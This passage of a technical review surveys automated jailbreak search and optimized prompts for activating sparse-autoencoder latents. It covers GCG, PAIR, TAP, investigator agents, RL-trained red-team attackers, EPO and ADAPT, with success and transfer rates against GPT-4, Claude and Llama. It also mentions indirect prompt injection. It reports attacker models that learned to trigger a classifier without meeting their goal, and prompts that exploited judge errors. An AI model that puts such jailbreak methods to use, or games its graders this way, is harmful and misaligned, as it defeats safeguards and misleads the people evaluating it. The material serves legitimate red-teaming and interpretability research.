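TAP succeeded on 90% of requests against GPT-4 with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for the best earlier method. When Mehrotra and colleagues allowed only one variation per round, success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Removing pruning had a smaller effect on success but nearly doubled the number of queries.

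The check for drift matters because rewriting can make a request harmless, and the target may answer it only for that reason. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "jailbreak tax" and lists PAIR among the affected methods. GCG is less prone to this problem because it leaves the request unchanged.

### Revising explanations of latents

Interpretability researchers now use almost the same loop, with a measured activation instead of the judge's verdict. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 reads the ten corpus passages that most strongly activate a latent and proposes four explanations. For each explanation, it writes a text that should activate the latent if the explanation is correct, and the program measures whether it does. GPT-5 then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation, or writes a different test.

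Tests that fail are often the most informative. Neuronpedia described one latent in Gemma 2 2B as tracking mentions of multithreading, especially locks (which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once). SAGE confirmed that the latent fires on locks in Python, C++ and Java code, and found that it does not fire on a sentence about turning the lock on a door.

Han and colleagues measured how reliably text written from an explanation activates the latent it describes. SAGE beat Neuronpedia's method in all four layers they tested in each of three models. Its scores ranged from 0.97 in an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, where Neuronpedia's method scored 0.75, to 0.23 in a layer of Qwen3-4B, where Neuronpedia's method scored 0.12. They sampled only ten latents per layer, so the individual figures are rough.

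A more recent agent, DAFI, tests for near misses systematically. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, have a model write some prompts that should activate the latent if the explanation is right and others, on closely related subjects, that should not. If a is the share of the first group that activates the latent and b is the share of the second group that doesn't, the explanation's score is

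2ab / (a + b).

An explanation that is too broad might have a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. Its score is 0.64, lower than the average of 0.7, because the formula penalizes a low value of either a or b. DAFI revises its explanations for up to ten rounds.

On 100 latents from Gemma 2 2B, DAFI scored 91.4% and SAGE 78.3%, and both used a little under 0.8 million tokens per latent. Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, Claude Code, scored 94.0% on a smaller sample of 25 with no budget limit, but used 13.3 million tokens per latent. DAFI can also start without a corpus. It puts each token in the vocabulary into a short template, measures the latent's response and builds its first explanation from the results. It scored 88.5% this way.

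These agents look for accurate explanations rather than the text that activates a latent most. In DAFI's tests, a prompt succeeds once the activation passes a threshold, so the agent gains nothing from a much higher activation. DAFI also examines how amplifying each latent changes the model's output. Among latents with reliable descriptions of both what activates them and what amplifying them does, the two descriptions differed in meaning 70.7% of the time. Researchers may therefore learn little about a latent's effect on behavior from a prompt that strongly activates it.

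### Training a model to write the inputs

PAIR and TAP start from scratch on every request. An alternative is to train the model that writes the inputs, so that it learns what works on a particular target. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of doing this on a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind chatbot, using a classifier to detect offensive replies.

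"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" first had a model write half a million questions without training it for the task, and 3.7% of them (18,444) got an offensive reply. It then used these successful questions as examples in the model's prompt, as fine-tuning data, and as the starting point for reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for each question that got an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning raised the rate to over 40%, but 78% of the resulting questions contained the word "invisible" because the model had converged on one successful pattern. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model preserved more variety but led to fewer offensive replies.

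The OpenAI paper *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to generate attacks that are both varied and successful. A language model first generates many different goals, each with a yes-or-no question for judging whether an attack has achieved it. A second model learns to write attacks for these goals. In training, it makes five attempts at each goal, can see its earlier attempts, and gets a higher reward when a new one differs from them in style. To measure style, each attack is represented as a list of numbers, and the part that reflects the goal is removed so that changing the subject doesn't count as a new style.

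The target was GPT-4 Turbo. In the table, higher diversity scores mean that the attacks resembled each other less.

| Training of the attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one example in the instructions | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Full method | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Success here meant that a moderation classifier had flagged unsafe content of any kind. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the attacks had achieved their specific goals, the success rate for the multi-step methods was 3%. The attacker had mostly learned to trigger the classifier without achieving the goal. The method did better on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that the model reads while working for a user. No general classifier exists for that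 task, so the goal-specific questions were the only measure of success. The full method succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for an untrained attacker.

### Investigator agents

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train a model to run the target backward. The target takes a prompt x and gives a probability p_m(y | x) to each response y. The investigator takes a desired response y and produces prompts x with probability p_θ(x | y). Training maximizes

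E[log p_m(y | x)] + β₁ H(p_θ) − β₂ H(p_θ, p_m),

averaged over many desired responses. The first term is the score that GCG uses. The second is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, which is high when it produces many different ones. The third is their cross-entropy under the target model, so subtracting it rewards fluency, as in EPO. The weights β₁ and β₂ set the importance of variety and fluency.

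When both weights equal 1, the expression is the average of

log p_m(y | x) + log p_m(x) − log p_θ(x | y).

By Bayes' rule, p_m(y | x) p_m(x) = p_m(y) p_m(x | y), so the average equals

log p_m(y) − KL(p_θ(x | y) ‖ p_m(x | y)).

The investigator can't affect the first part. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they match. The ideal investigator therefore reproduces the target model's posterior, p_m(x | y), which is the probability that prompt x came before response y.

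Suppose only two prompts can lead to a given response. An ordinary prompt has a probability of 0.01 as a piece of text and leads to the response 10% of the time. A gibberish prompt has a probability of 0.0001 and leads to it 90% of the time. GCG would select the gibberish prompt. Multiplying the two numbers for each prompt gives 0.001 and 0.00009, so the posterior probability of the ordinary prompt is about 92%.

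In practice, Li and colleagues gave variety and fluency less weight. Their first experiment used β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.1. With these weights, the ideal investigator in the example would choose the gibberish about 95% of the time. They found that starting from a pretrained language model also pushes the investigator toward fluent text, which probably explains why most of its prompts were still readable. The posterior therefore describes the trained models only loosely, though it explains the idea well.

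Training has three stages:

1. The target responds to a large number of existing prompts (a million in one experiment), and the investigator learns to predict each prompt from the response. Running the target forward is easy, so examples of the harder backward task cost little.
2. The investigator writes several prompts for each desired response. A method called direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains it to favor those that make the response more likely.
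3. The second stage tends to settle on one strategy, usually telling the target to repeat the desired text. Li and colleagues therefore train further investigators with a penalty for prompts that the earlier ones would have written, and combine them all. This procedure is a form of Frank–Wolfe optimization, a standard algorithm that builds a solution by averaging successive answers.

To elicit the response "over the lazy dog", one strategy is to ask the model to repeat it, and another is to write the first half of the sentence. The penalty leads later investigators to strategies like the second, such as opening with a topic heading or a summary that the response naturally continues.

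When a researcher can describe a behavior but has no exact response in mind, one model first writes a response that fits the description, and the investigator then finds a prompt that elicits it. Training a single investigator directly on the description gave no improvement over the first stage.

The target was Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. The table shows how often at least one of 25 prompts succeeded.

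| Task | Test cases | First stage only | All stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce an exact harmful sentence | 574 | 2.6% | 97.7% |
| Comply with a harmful request | 50 | 42% | 98% |
| State a common misconception | 3,600 | 81.7% | 85.2% |
| Show a trait from a psychiatric manual | 3,804 | 75.5% | 80.7% |

On a fifth task, finding prompts for 4,096 passages of ordinary text, the full method's best prompts also made the response more likely than the best prompts from either earlier stage did. The later stages helped a lot when safety training discourages the desired response, but only a little for misconceptions and odd traits, which the model produced fairly readily anyway. Language models judged most of these results, and Li and colleagues saw some prompts that exploited the judge's mistakes.

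Prompts written for Llama 3.1 8B also worked on Llama 3.3 70B for 98% of the harmful requests and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 26%. The first-stage data came from real chatbot conversations, which may include jailbreaks that people wrote. With only synthetic conversations, the rate was still 88% on the larger Llama but zero on Claude. The transfer to Claude may therefore have depended on tricks that people had already discovered.

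### Combining a writing model with gradient search

A writing model can change many words at once, which would help EPO when it gets stuck. EPO's gradients contain information about the latent that a writing model lacks. Graham and colleagues combined the approaches in two extensions of EPO.

Every 50 iterations, EPO-Assist gives GPT-4o EPO's current prompts, ranked by activation, and instructs it to write grammatical paraphrases of the best ones and new texts that try out different guesses about what they have in common. EPO then continues from GPT-4o's outputs. GPT-4o doesn't see the latent's description, so it can't repeat the description's mistakes.

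EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, but LLaDA learned to fill in masked words anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. Every 15 iterations, the method freezes the 25% of tokens that activate the latent most, plus each of the others with a probability of 25%, and LLaDA rewrites the rest. In a 36-token prompt, this freezes nine tokens for their activation and about seven at random, leaving about 20 to rewrite. The method needs a separate activation for each token, so Graham and colleagues did not use it when the score was the probability of an output word.

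Both extensions add little time to a search. By Graham and colleagues' timings, GPT-4o adds about 13% and LLaDA about 3%. Both reached higher activations than plain EPO on a majority of latents.

Turbal and colleagues rely more heavily on diffusion infilling, which they use for jailbreaks. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Diffusion, works much like GCG but gets its replacement tokens from a diffusion model instead of the gradient. It therefore needs the target's token probabilities but not its weights. They report that it had the highest success rate of the methods they compared and that filters detected its prompts less often. They also describe a 2025 method by Lüdke and colleagues that gives a diffusion model the desired response and has it fill in the prompt, which is close to what an investigator does. Turbal and colleagues think this method often fails on difficult targets because it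 samples prompts without optimizing them precisely.

### Habits and refusals of the writing model

Every model that writes inputs has biases that affect which ones a search finds. Perez and colleagues warn that a model will write more about some topics and groups of people than others, and they generated hundreds of thousands of questions partly to compensate. Questions written by people are biased in different ways. Of the questions that paid testers had written for an earlier dataset, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the model-written ones, so the two sets probably cover different kinds of failure.

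The choice of model also matters in hybrid methods. Graham and colleagues tried EPO-Assist with the smaller GPT-4o mini on a task where the search edits a sentence in a story to change the word the target model predicts later. GPT-4o mini mostly tidied the text and lost some of the effect on the prediction, while GPT-4o stayed closer to EPO's candidates. But more of GPT-4o mini's sentences were fluent enough to count, and its version won in 60% of those cases.

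For red-teaming, a more basic problem is that the writing model may refuse to help. In tests of PAIR against Vicuna, GPT-3.5 had the lowest success rate of three attackers, at 69%, compared with 78% for Vicuna itself and 88% for the open model Mixtral. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training lowered its success rate, although GPT-3.5 also had more trouble with the required output format. Beutel and colleagues avoided refusals by training their attacker from a model without safety guardrails, which OpenAI had available. A red-teamer outside a large developer would have to use an open model or a commercial one that may refuse.

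## Benchmark tests of text that activates a chosen feature

Nobody knows in advance which text activates a given neuron or latent most strongly, so researchers compare the activation a search reaches with the highest they can find in a corpus, or with what other searches reach. Three such comparisons include EPO, and two of those also include GCG. EPO beats GCG on more than 90% of latents in one, but GCG beats EPO on nearly two-thirds in the other.

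### Sixty searches for one neuron

Thompson and colleagues examined the Pythia-12B neuron that fires on "for example" and similar phrases. The highest activation in each of their 60 EPO runs varied from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, it varied from 0 to 8.6.

Almost all text that activates the neuron above 5 has to do with examples, but many unrelated prompts can bring its activation up to 5. A researcher who ran EPO only once and got one of the weaker results could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the neuron.

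The runs showed that the neuron responds to misspelled phrases, combined phrases, and the Spanish "ejemplo". One fairly ordinary prompt with a combined phrase, "(ie example, if", reached an activation of 6.71. Thompson and colleagues suspect that the model detects several phrases separately, so that a prompt containing more of them activates the neuron more, though they did not trace the circuit to confirm this. The prompt with the highest activation, 10.16, is mostly gibberish followed by "example,".

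EPO's prompts were compared with the 64 passages that most activated the neuron in 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, which is about average for real text of this length, EPO's prompts activated the neuron by 1 to 1.5 units more than those passages. At the published settings, 60 runs test about 4.6 million prompts, or 55 million tokens, so EPO did better with about a ninth as much text. However, EPO also had to compute gradients, and the same corpus scan can be reused for other neurons.

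A neuron in layer 3 was harder to interpret. EPO's prompts again activated it more strongly than the best corpus passage, which reached 4.6, but they didn't reveal a clear pattern. The neuron seemed to respond to words for components, such as "modules" and "subsystem", to numbered list items, and to the word "depending".

Thompson and colleagues also tested random directions in the model's activations, 50 in each of seven layers. For each direction, they compared EPO with 1,024 random prompts and with a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile. When they counted all prompts, EPO aligned the activations with the target direction better than either alternative. When they counted only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the corpus did slightly better, so much of EPO's advantage came from strange text. A random direction may not represent anything, so this experiment is better evidence of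 the search's power than of its value for interpretation.

### SAE latents with a fluency filter

The paper that introduced EPO did not apply the method to SAE latents. Cardoso and colleagues credit Shabalin and colleagues (2024) with showing that EPO also works on these latents and produces moderately interpretable prompts. The first large comparison was ContextBench, a benchmark that Graham and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

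Graham and colleagues chose 205 latents by hand from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They wanted variety in how often a latent fires, how many different words trigger it, and whether it fires on single tokens or across a whole passage. The set includes latents for semicolons, the German language and refusal. They left out latents that fire on more than 2% or less than 0.001% of tokens.

Each search ran three times per latent, for 150 rounds, on 36-token prompts that began as random web text. The score was the highest activation at any token divided by the highest activation among the corpus examples, so a score above 1 means the prompt activated the latent more strongly than any of those examples did. Only outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 counted. The table gives the results for Gemma.

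| Method | Latents with a countable output | Mean score | Share of latents on which EPO won |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 101 | 3.11 | – |
| EPO-Assist | 101 | 3.56 | 38.0% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 101 | 3.79 | 37.0% |
| GCG | 80 | 2.11 | 92.4% |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 0.45 | 97.3% |
| Corpus examples | 99 | 0.85 | 95.1% |

The win rates are based on fewer latents than the size of the benchmark suggests. They match the figures in the paper's appendix, which cover only the 102 Gemma latents, and two methods can be compared only on latents where both have an output in the permitted range. The win rates correspond to 73 of 79 latents for GCG and 72 of 74 for GPT-4o. For corpus examples, the appendix gives 95.9% (94 of 98), which fits the rest of the table better than 95.1%. These margins are still far too large to be due to chance. The differences among the three versions of EPO are much smaller. EPO-Assist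 beat plain EPO on 57% of latents, with a 95% confidence interval from 47% to 66%.

The mean scores are less trustworthy than the win rates. Each score is divided by the latent's corpus maximum, so no corpus example should score above 1. One scored 35.38, so the maximum used must be wrong for at least some latents. This doesn't affect the win rates, because both methods' scores for a given latent are divided by the same number.

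The advantage of the EPO methods grew with the variety of words that trigger a latent. The EPO methods found much higher activations for latents that respond to many different words than for single-word latents, while GPT-4o and the corpus examples hardly improved. A plausible reason is that one prompt can include several of the related words that trigger such a latent.

### Why GPT-4o did badly

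GPT-4o relied on the descriptions and corpus examples it was given, which were misleading for some latents, such as the ones described earlier for the number "1" and for celebrities. EPO used neither the descriptions nor the examples, and it found inputs that strongly activated both of those latents.

The comparison also put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, because EPO measured the activation of every prompt it tried, while GPT-4o received no scores for its sentences. An agent such as SAGE, from Han and colleagues, receives measured activations and can abandon a bad description. ContextBench didn't include such an agent, so the 97.3% is weak evidence of how EPO would compare with a writing model that gets feedback.

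The fluency filter also hurt GPT-4o. Only 261 of its 612 outputs (43%) were in range, compared with 90% for EPO. GPT-4o writes smoothly, so the filter presumably rejected most of the others for being too predictable rather than too strange. GPT-4o's mean score was 0.45 for outputs in range and 0.68 overall, which implies that the rejected outputs activated the latents more, with a mean of about 0.85, though still well below EPO's score.

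### Editing a story

GPT-4o performed best on ContextBench's second task, which is to rewrite one sentence of a short story so that the target model predicts a different word later on. In one story, Max goes hiking and reaches the summit either "injured" or "triumphant". EPO changed a sentence about checking the forecast and packing water so that Max "chose unsuitable gear", which made "injured" more likely. The score is the change in the gap between the two words' logits, the raw numbers from which a model computes probabilities.

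GPT-4o beat EPO on 87.5% of stories, EPO-Assist on 83.3%, and sentences written by people on 98.5%. The task suits a writing model, since anyone who knows the desired word can think of a sentence that leads to it. GPT-4o was given the word, while the copy of GPT-4o inside EPO-Assist had to guess the search's target from EPO's candidates. EPO-Assist still beat plain EPO on 68.8% of stories.

GPT-4o's lead is partly due to the scoring rules, though. Graham and colleagues compared each method's best output in the permitted range, and a method with more outputs in that range has a better chance of a high maximum. GPT-4o had 2,639, EPO had 374, people had 67 and GCG had none. Over all outputs, including the gibberish, GPT-4o and EPO improved the gap by almost the same amount on average (2.39 and 2.40).

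Many of EPO's solutions were also shortcuts. In a sample of 20 stories, it inserted the target word in eight, as did GCG. Thompson and colleagues had avoided this in their tests on output words by rejecting any prompt that contained the target. In a story about a healthcare plan that experts might call "rash" or "sound", EPO added a nearly meaningless sentence containing "shingles" and "fever", which brought out the medical sense of "rash". Another edit only added "however" to a sentence about new locks and an alarm system, and the model switched its prediction from "secure" to "vulnerable". Graham and colleagues point out that such shortcuts can be informative, because they show what the model's prediction depends on.

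### Raw activation on 486 latents

Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT with GCG, BEAST and EPO on 486 latents of Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers between 3 and 25. They sorted candidate latents by the same three properties as ContextBench, but used formulas instead of judging by hand. For instance, they defined a latent's locality as its highest activation in a passage divided by the sum of its activations in that passage, averaged over the top passages. A latent that fires on only one token scores 1, and one that fires equally on four tokens scores 0.25.

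Prompts were about ten tokens long and were scored only by the raw activation at the last token. For each pair of methods, the table shows which one won and on what share of the latents.

| Pairing | Winner | Share of latents won |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT and BEAST | ADAPT | 84.0% |
| ADAPT and EPO | ADAPT | 78.6% |
| ADAPT and GCG | ADAPT | 70.4% |
| GCG and EPO | GCG | 63.2% |
| GCG and BEAST | GCG | 56.4% |
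| BEAST and EPO | BEAST | 50.2% |

On average, ADAPT matched or beat every other method in each of the six layers. GCG was the best of the older methods in the early layers, and BEAST did slightly better than GCG in the last ones. Cardoso and colleagues also counted how often each method's prompt ranked well against the latent's 15 strongest corpus examples. There were many latents on which only ADAPT succeeded and very few on which only GCG did.

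All of these runs were short. GCG worked on six prompts for 50 rounds, with at most 32 candidates per prompt in each round, so it tested no more than 9,600 candidates. Zou and colleagues let it test 256,000 when they attacked chatbots. An interpretability researcher is likely to want a search that takes 80 seconds per latent, but GCG might close some of the gap if it ran longer.

Cardoso and colleagues tried a harder task too, which was to activate two latents with one prompt. Adding the two activations together would let the search maximize one latent and ignore the other. Following Shabalin and colleagues, they scored activations a and b as

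(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10,

which strongly favors balance. Activations of 5 and 5 score 5,120, while 9 and 1 score about 3,260, and 10 and 0 score only 10. For a latent about the Marvel films and one about magnets, ADAPT found a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark. The method worked when one latent fired on a particular word and the other on a general subject. Two latents that each need their own word at the last position may be impossible to combine.

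### How well the gradient ranks tokens

To find out why GCG often fails on latents, Cardoso and colleagues replayed its searches on 50 of them. At each recorded prompt, they generated 64 new swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient scores and 64 from the model's own predictions. They then measured which swaps raised the activation and where those swaps ranked by gradient score.

Within the top 1,024, tokens near the bottom of the list were nearly as likely to help as those near the top, though the largest improvements tended to come from the top ranks. Among tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, better-ranked ones helped more often, so the gradient carries some information.

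GCG loses little when helpful swaps are spread evenly through its shortlist, because it picks from the shortlist at random and tests its picks. The more serious problem is that some helpful tokens never make the shortlist. Many helpful swaps drawn from the model's predictions had mediocre gradient ranks, and some ranked near the very bottom. The lowest-ranked were mostly punctuation and formatting, which the gradient seems to undervalue systematically. ADAPT can find such tokens because half of its rounds use the model's predictions.

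A second experiment measured how much GCG depends on its starting point. Cardoso and colleagues tested the best of the six starting prompts from their main comparison, text generated by a language model, and the worst, a string of random tokens. They ran GCG three times from each prompt on 50 latents from the last three layers, chosen to include more of the difficult ones.

Text generated from the best starting prompt activated the feature more strongly than text from the worst in 62% of cases, a modest advantage. Runs from the same prompt also gave different results because GCG chooses its swaps at random. The highest and lowest of three such runs typically differed by 20% of the corpus maximum, so running GCG several times is worthwhile even with a good starting prompt.

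### Why the two benchmarks disagree about EPO

Graham and colleagues and Cardoso and colleagues tested GCG and EPO on the same model, but they changed nearly everything else.

| | Graham and colleagues | Cardoso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 15 and above | Six layers from 3 to 25 |
| Activation that counts | Highest at any token | At the last token |
| Fluency | Cross-entropy from 3 to 9 only | Ignored |
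| GCG | Three runs with one prompt each | Six independent prompts |
| EPO | Three runs with eight prompts each | One population of six |
| Rounds | 150 | 50 |
| Result | EPO wins on 92.4% of latents | GCG wins on 63.2% of latents |

The fluency filter probably contributed to EPO's lead over GCG, since it rejected 59% of GCG's outputs and left GCG with none for 22 of the 102 latents. But it can't fully explain the lead, because EPO also had the higher mean score when all outputs were counted, at 3.33 compared with 2.18 for GCG.

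The division of computing time probably matters more. In ContextBench, GCG is EPO with a population of one, so if each prompt had the same number of children, EPO tested eight times as many candidates. Cardoso and colleagues gave both methods six prompts and took the best one. GCG's six were separate attempts, whereas EPO's population tends to fill with variations on one prompt. EPO also used some of its computation on fluency, which brought it no benefit in this comparison. Cardoso and colleagues say that EPO here resembles a single GCG run with extra resources devoted to fluent variations.

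GCG does best in early layers, which ContextBench does not include, so the second study's choice of layers should favor GCG. However, Cardoso and colleagues describe EPO as underperforming throughout, so the choice of layers is unlikely to be the main reason.

The ranking in ContextBench is fragile. When Graham and colleagues used the average activation over the whole prompt instead of the highest, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents, even with the fluency filter still in place. They consider the average a worse target, partly because the corpus examples come from a database that selects for the highest activation. Even so, neither benchmark shows that EPO or GCG is generally better at activating latents. The evidence favors EPO when the prompt must be fairly ordinary text, and several independent GCG runs otherwise.

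### The dispute over fluency

Graham and colleagues want fluent prompts partly because they expect such prompts to reveal more about the model's mechanisms and to represent patterns that generalize. Cardoso and colleagues reply that the usual reasons for fluency come from jailbreaking and don't apply to the study of latents. A researcher studying a latent has no perplexity filter to evade. The researcher also specifies exactly which internal activation the prompt must raise, whereas an attacker's prompt can succeed through many different internal pathways.

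A fluency penalty might still help in two ways, and Cardoso and colleagues tested both. First, it might steer the search away from dead ends and so lead to higher activations. They added penalties of four strengths to GCG, and the stronger ones lowered activations across the set of difficult latents.

The other is that the penalty might make prompts easier to understand. Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, judged prompts for 60 latents from plain GCG, GCG with a moderate penalty (λ = 1), and ADAPT. They saw an explanation of each latent and its top corpus examples, then rated each prompt from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the examples). Their agreement was moderate, at 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The penalty did not significantly change the ratings, but ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher.

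For GCG, activation and rating correlated at 0.645, so activation accounts for about 42% of the variation in the ratings. This correlation may be somewhat inflated, because Cardoso and colleagues added ten of the 60 latents for their high activations, and a wider range of values tends to strengthen a correlation. The great majority of prompts that exceeded the corpus maximum were interpretable, even though they were optimized without a fluency constraint.

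This is decent evidence that fluency penalties are less useful than EPO's design assumes, but the raters tested only one penalty strength, which may have been too weak. Most of the latents came from the last three layers, where activations are typically much higher, and a penalty of 1 has little effect when activations are large. Thompson and colleagues warn that their settings suit a target on about the same scale as cross-entropy. ADAPT's better ratings don't resolve the question, because ADAPT applies a fluency penalty of up to 3 in its later rounds. These results also don't test whether fluent prompts are more likely to occur in real use, which is a separate reason to want them.

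Cross-entropy is also only a rough measure of readability. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that generic and repetitive text scores well, and that the score depends on which model computes it. They found a strong correlation with human ratings of fluency using 80 sentences from the story task, each surrounded by a story. The correlation might be weaker for isolated prompts that target a latent.

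*Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (Saini, Tang and Liu, 2026), a later study of other models, suggests that the value of fluency also depends on the target. The study used EPO on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. It targeted a direction associated with a trait such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, rather than a single latent. Saini, Tang and Liu computed one version of the direction from the model's activations and another from the 20 most relevant SAE latents, then searched for eight-token prompts that pushed the model away from the direction.

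Without such a prompt, Llama gave the sycophantic answer 72.5% of the time on two-choice questions. The best prompts lowered the rate to about 50% for both Llama and Qwen. On Gemma, the rate fell from 82% to 63% with one version of the direction and to 71% with the other. Prompts aimed at a random direction had almost no effect on sycophancy, so the reduction depended on which direction was targeted.

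The most effective prompts were often fragments in several languages, and reading them revealed little about sycophancy. Cardoso and colleagues, by contrast, found high-activation prompts easy to interpret. The difference is probably that many SAE latents respond to a recognizable word or subject, which a strong prompt will contain, while no particular word indicates the absence of sycophancy. Starting from a relevant sentence made the prompts more readable. One search that started from "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully" ended with "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions", and the rate of sycophantic answers dropped from 71% to 52%.

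Some of these prompts succeeded just by inserting the letter "b". The sycophantic answer was often labeled "(A)", so this made the model more likely to choose the other answer. Random guessing would also produce a rate of 50%, so that rate doesn't show that the model had started to judge the questions on their merits.

### Whether a higher activation explains more

All these benchmarks mainly score activation or a change in output, but interpretability researchers want to know what a latent represents. A prompt that doubles the activation helps them only if it leads to a better explanation. Research on corpus examples partly supports a link between higher activation and better explanations.

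*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tested whether a judge could pick out the one passage that doesn't activate a latent from among several that do. Strong activations were easier to interpret, with accuracy up to 20% higher for passages from the top tenth of a latent's activations than for passages from the bottom tenth. But weaker activations also carry information, since accuracy for the most interpretable latents stayed above 75% even with weakly activating passages.

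Explanations based only on the strongest examples tend to be too narrow. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) scored explanations on 100 passages that activate a feature, spread evenly over weak and strong activations, and 100 that don't. Explanations written from the top examples were concise and rarely matched the wrong text, but they missed many passages that activate the feature more weakly. Explanations written from examples of all strengths were too broad. The usual practice of testing explanations on strong examples doesn't show when they are too narrow.

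Prompt search goes further, because it looks for text that activates the feature more strongly than any corpus example. Thompson and colleagues warn that this can mislead when the strongest triggers aren't typical, and suggest also searching for varied prompts at lower activations. A high activation may also be an artifact. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses GCG to find inputs that distort which concepts an SAE appears to detect. A feature search runs GCG the same way, so a researcher can't assume that a strongly activating prompt contains the concept.

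The ratings that Cardoso and colleagues collected don't test for this. Raters could see the explanation, so they judged whether they could recognize a known pattern, not whether they could discover it from the prompt. A clear pattern that differed from the corpus examples could score at most 4, although finding patterns that the corpus misses is one of the main reasons to search.

A more direct test would give a person or a model the optimized prompts, ask for an explanation, and score it on new text. *SAEExplainer* already scores explanations this way for latents of Gemma 2 27B, which is more than twice the size of Pythia-12B. It checks whether an explanation predicts what activates the latent and whether it describes the latent's effect on the model's output. Neither ContextBench nor the ADAPT study ran such a test on explanations written from optimized prompts. Graham and colleagues suggest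 only that optimized prompts could lead to more precise descriptions, based on individual cases such as the latent for the number "1".

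## Benchmark tests of jailbreak search

Published success rates for the same jailbreak attack can differ by tens of percentage points, depending on the judge, the requests and the target model.

### GCG's results in 2023

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on AdvBench, a benchmark they wrote. It has 500 harmful instructions that the model should refuse and 500 harmful strings that the attacker tries to make the model reproduce exactly. The table compares GCG with AutoPrompt.

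| Task | Model | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an exact string | Vicuna 7B | 25% | 88% |
| Reproduce an exact string | Llama 2 7B | 3% | 57% |
| Attempt a harmful request, one search per request | Vicuna 7B | 95% | 99% |
| Attempt a harmful request, one search per request | Llama 2 7B | 45% | 56% |
| Attempt 100 new requests, one string for all | Vicuna 7B | 98% | 98% |
| Attempt 100 new requests, one string for all | Llama 2 7B | 35% | 84% |

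Vicuna complied so readily that its results on the harmful requests barely distinguish the two methods. Surprisingly, on Llama 2, a single string optimized on 25 requests did better on new requests than strings optimized separately for each request. Perhaps optimizing for many requests at once keeps the search from overfitting to the wording of any one target reply.

Zou and colleagues then took strings optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open chat model, and tested them on commercial models with 388 new requests.

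| Target | Request alone | Best single string | Any of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as broken if at least one of four strings worked. That is reasonable for an attacker who can try four times, but it overstates how reliable each string was. Longer searches didn't always improve transfer, which rose during the first half of the 500 rounds and then declined, probably because the string was overfitting to the open models.

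### Whether the strings transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment on 13 open models. They judged replies with a classifier, Llama Guard, and measured the gain from each string as the model's compliance rate with the string minus its rate without it. The average gain was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and a version of Starling 7B. Developers had trained all three for safety using preferences between replies. Models without this training were often, but not always, easier to jailbreak.

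Running GCG directly on a preference-trained model didn't always work. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, three strings raised the rate of harmful replies by an average of only 4 percentage points. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They conclude that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable strings, but they don't rule out that such strings exist.

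*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a similar gap, with GCG succeeding on 57% of requests against GPT-3.5 and 4% against GPT-4. Vicuna was trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, so Vicuna and GPT-3.5 may simply share weaknesses.

More recent tests also suggest that transfer depends heavily on the target. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) optimized GCG suffixes on each of five open models and tried them on the other four. When they tried each string both before and after the request, 52% to 73% of the attacks worked against Vicuna, but none worked against Llama 2.

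In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) optimized GCG strings on Llama 2 7B. The strings worked on 79% of requests against Mistral 7B and 6% against Gemma 7B. They also worked on about 44% against two commercial models, but one was old (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and the other small (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). Dividing the same 500 steps among ten short runs and then continuing the best four raised average transfer from 52.5% to 69.7%. This fits the evidence from SAE latents that several independent GCG runs beat one long one.

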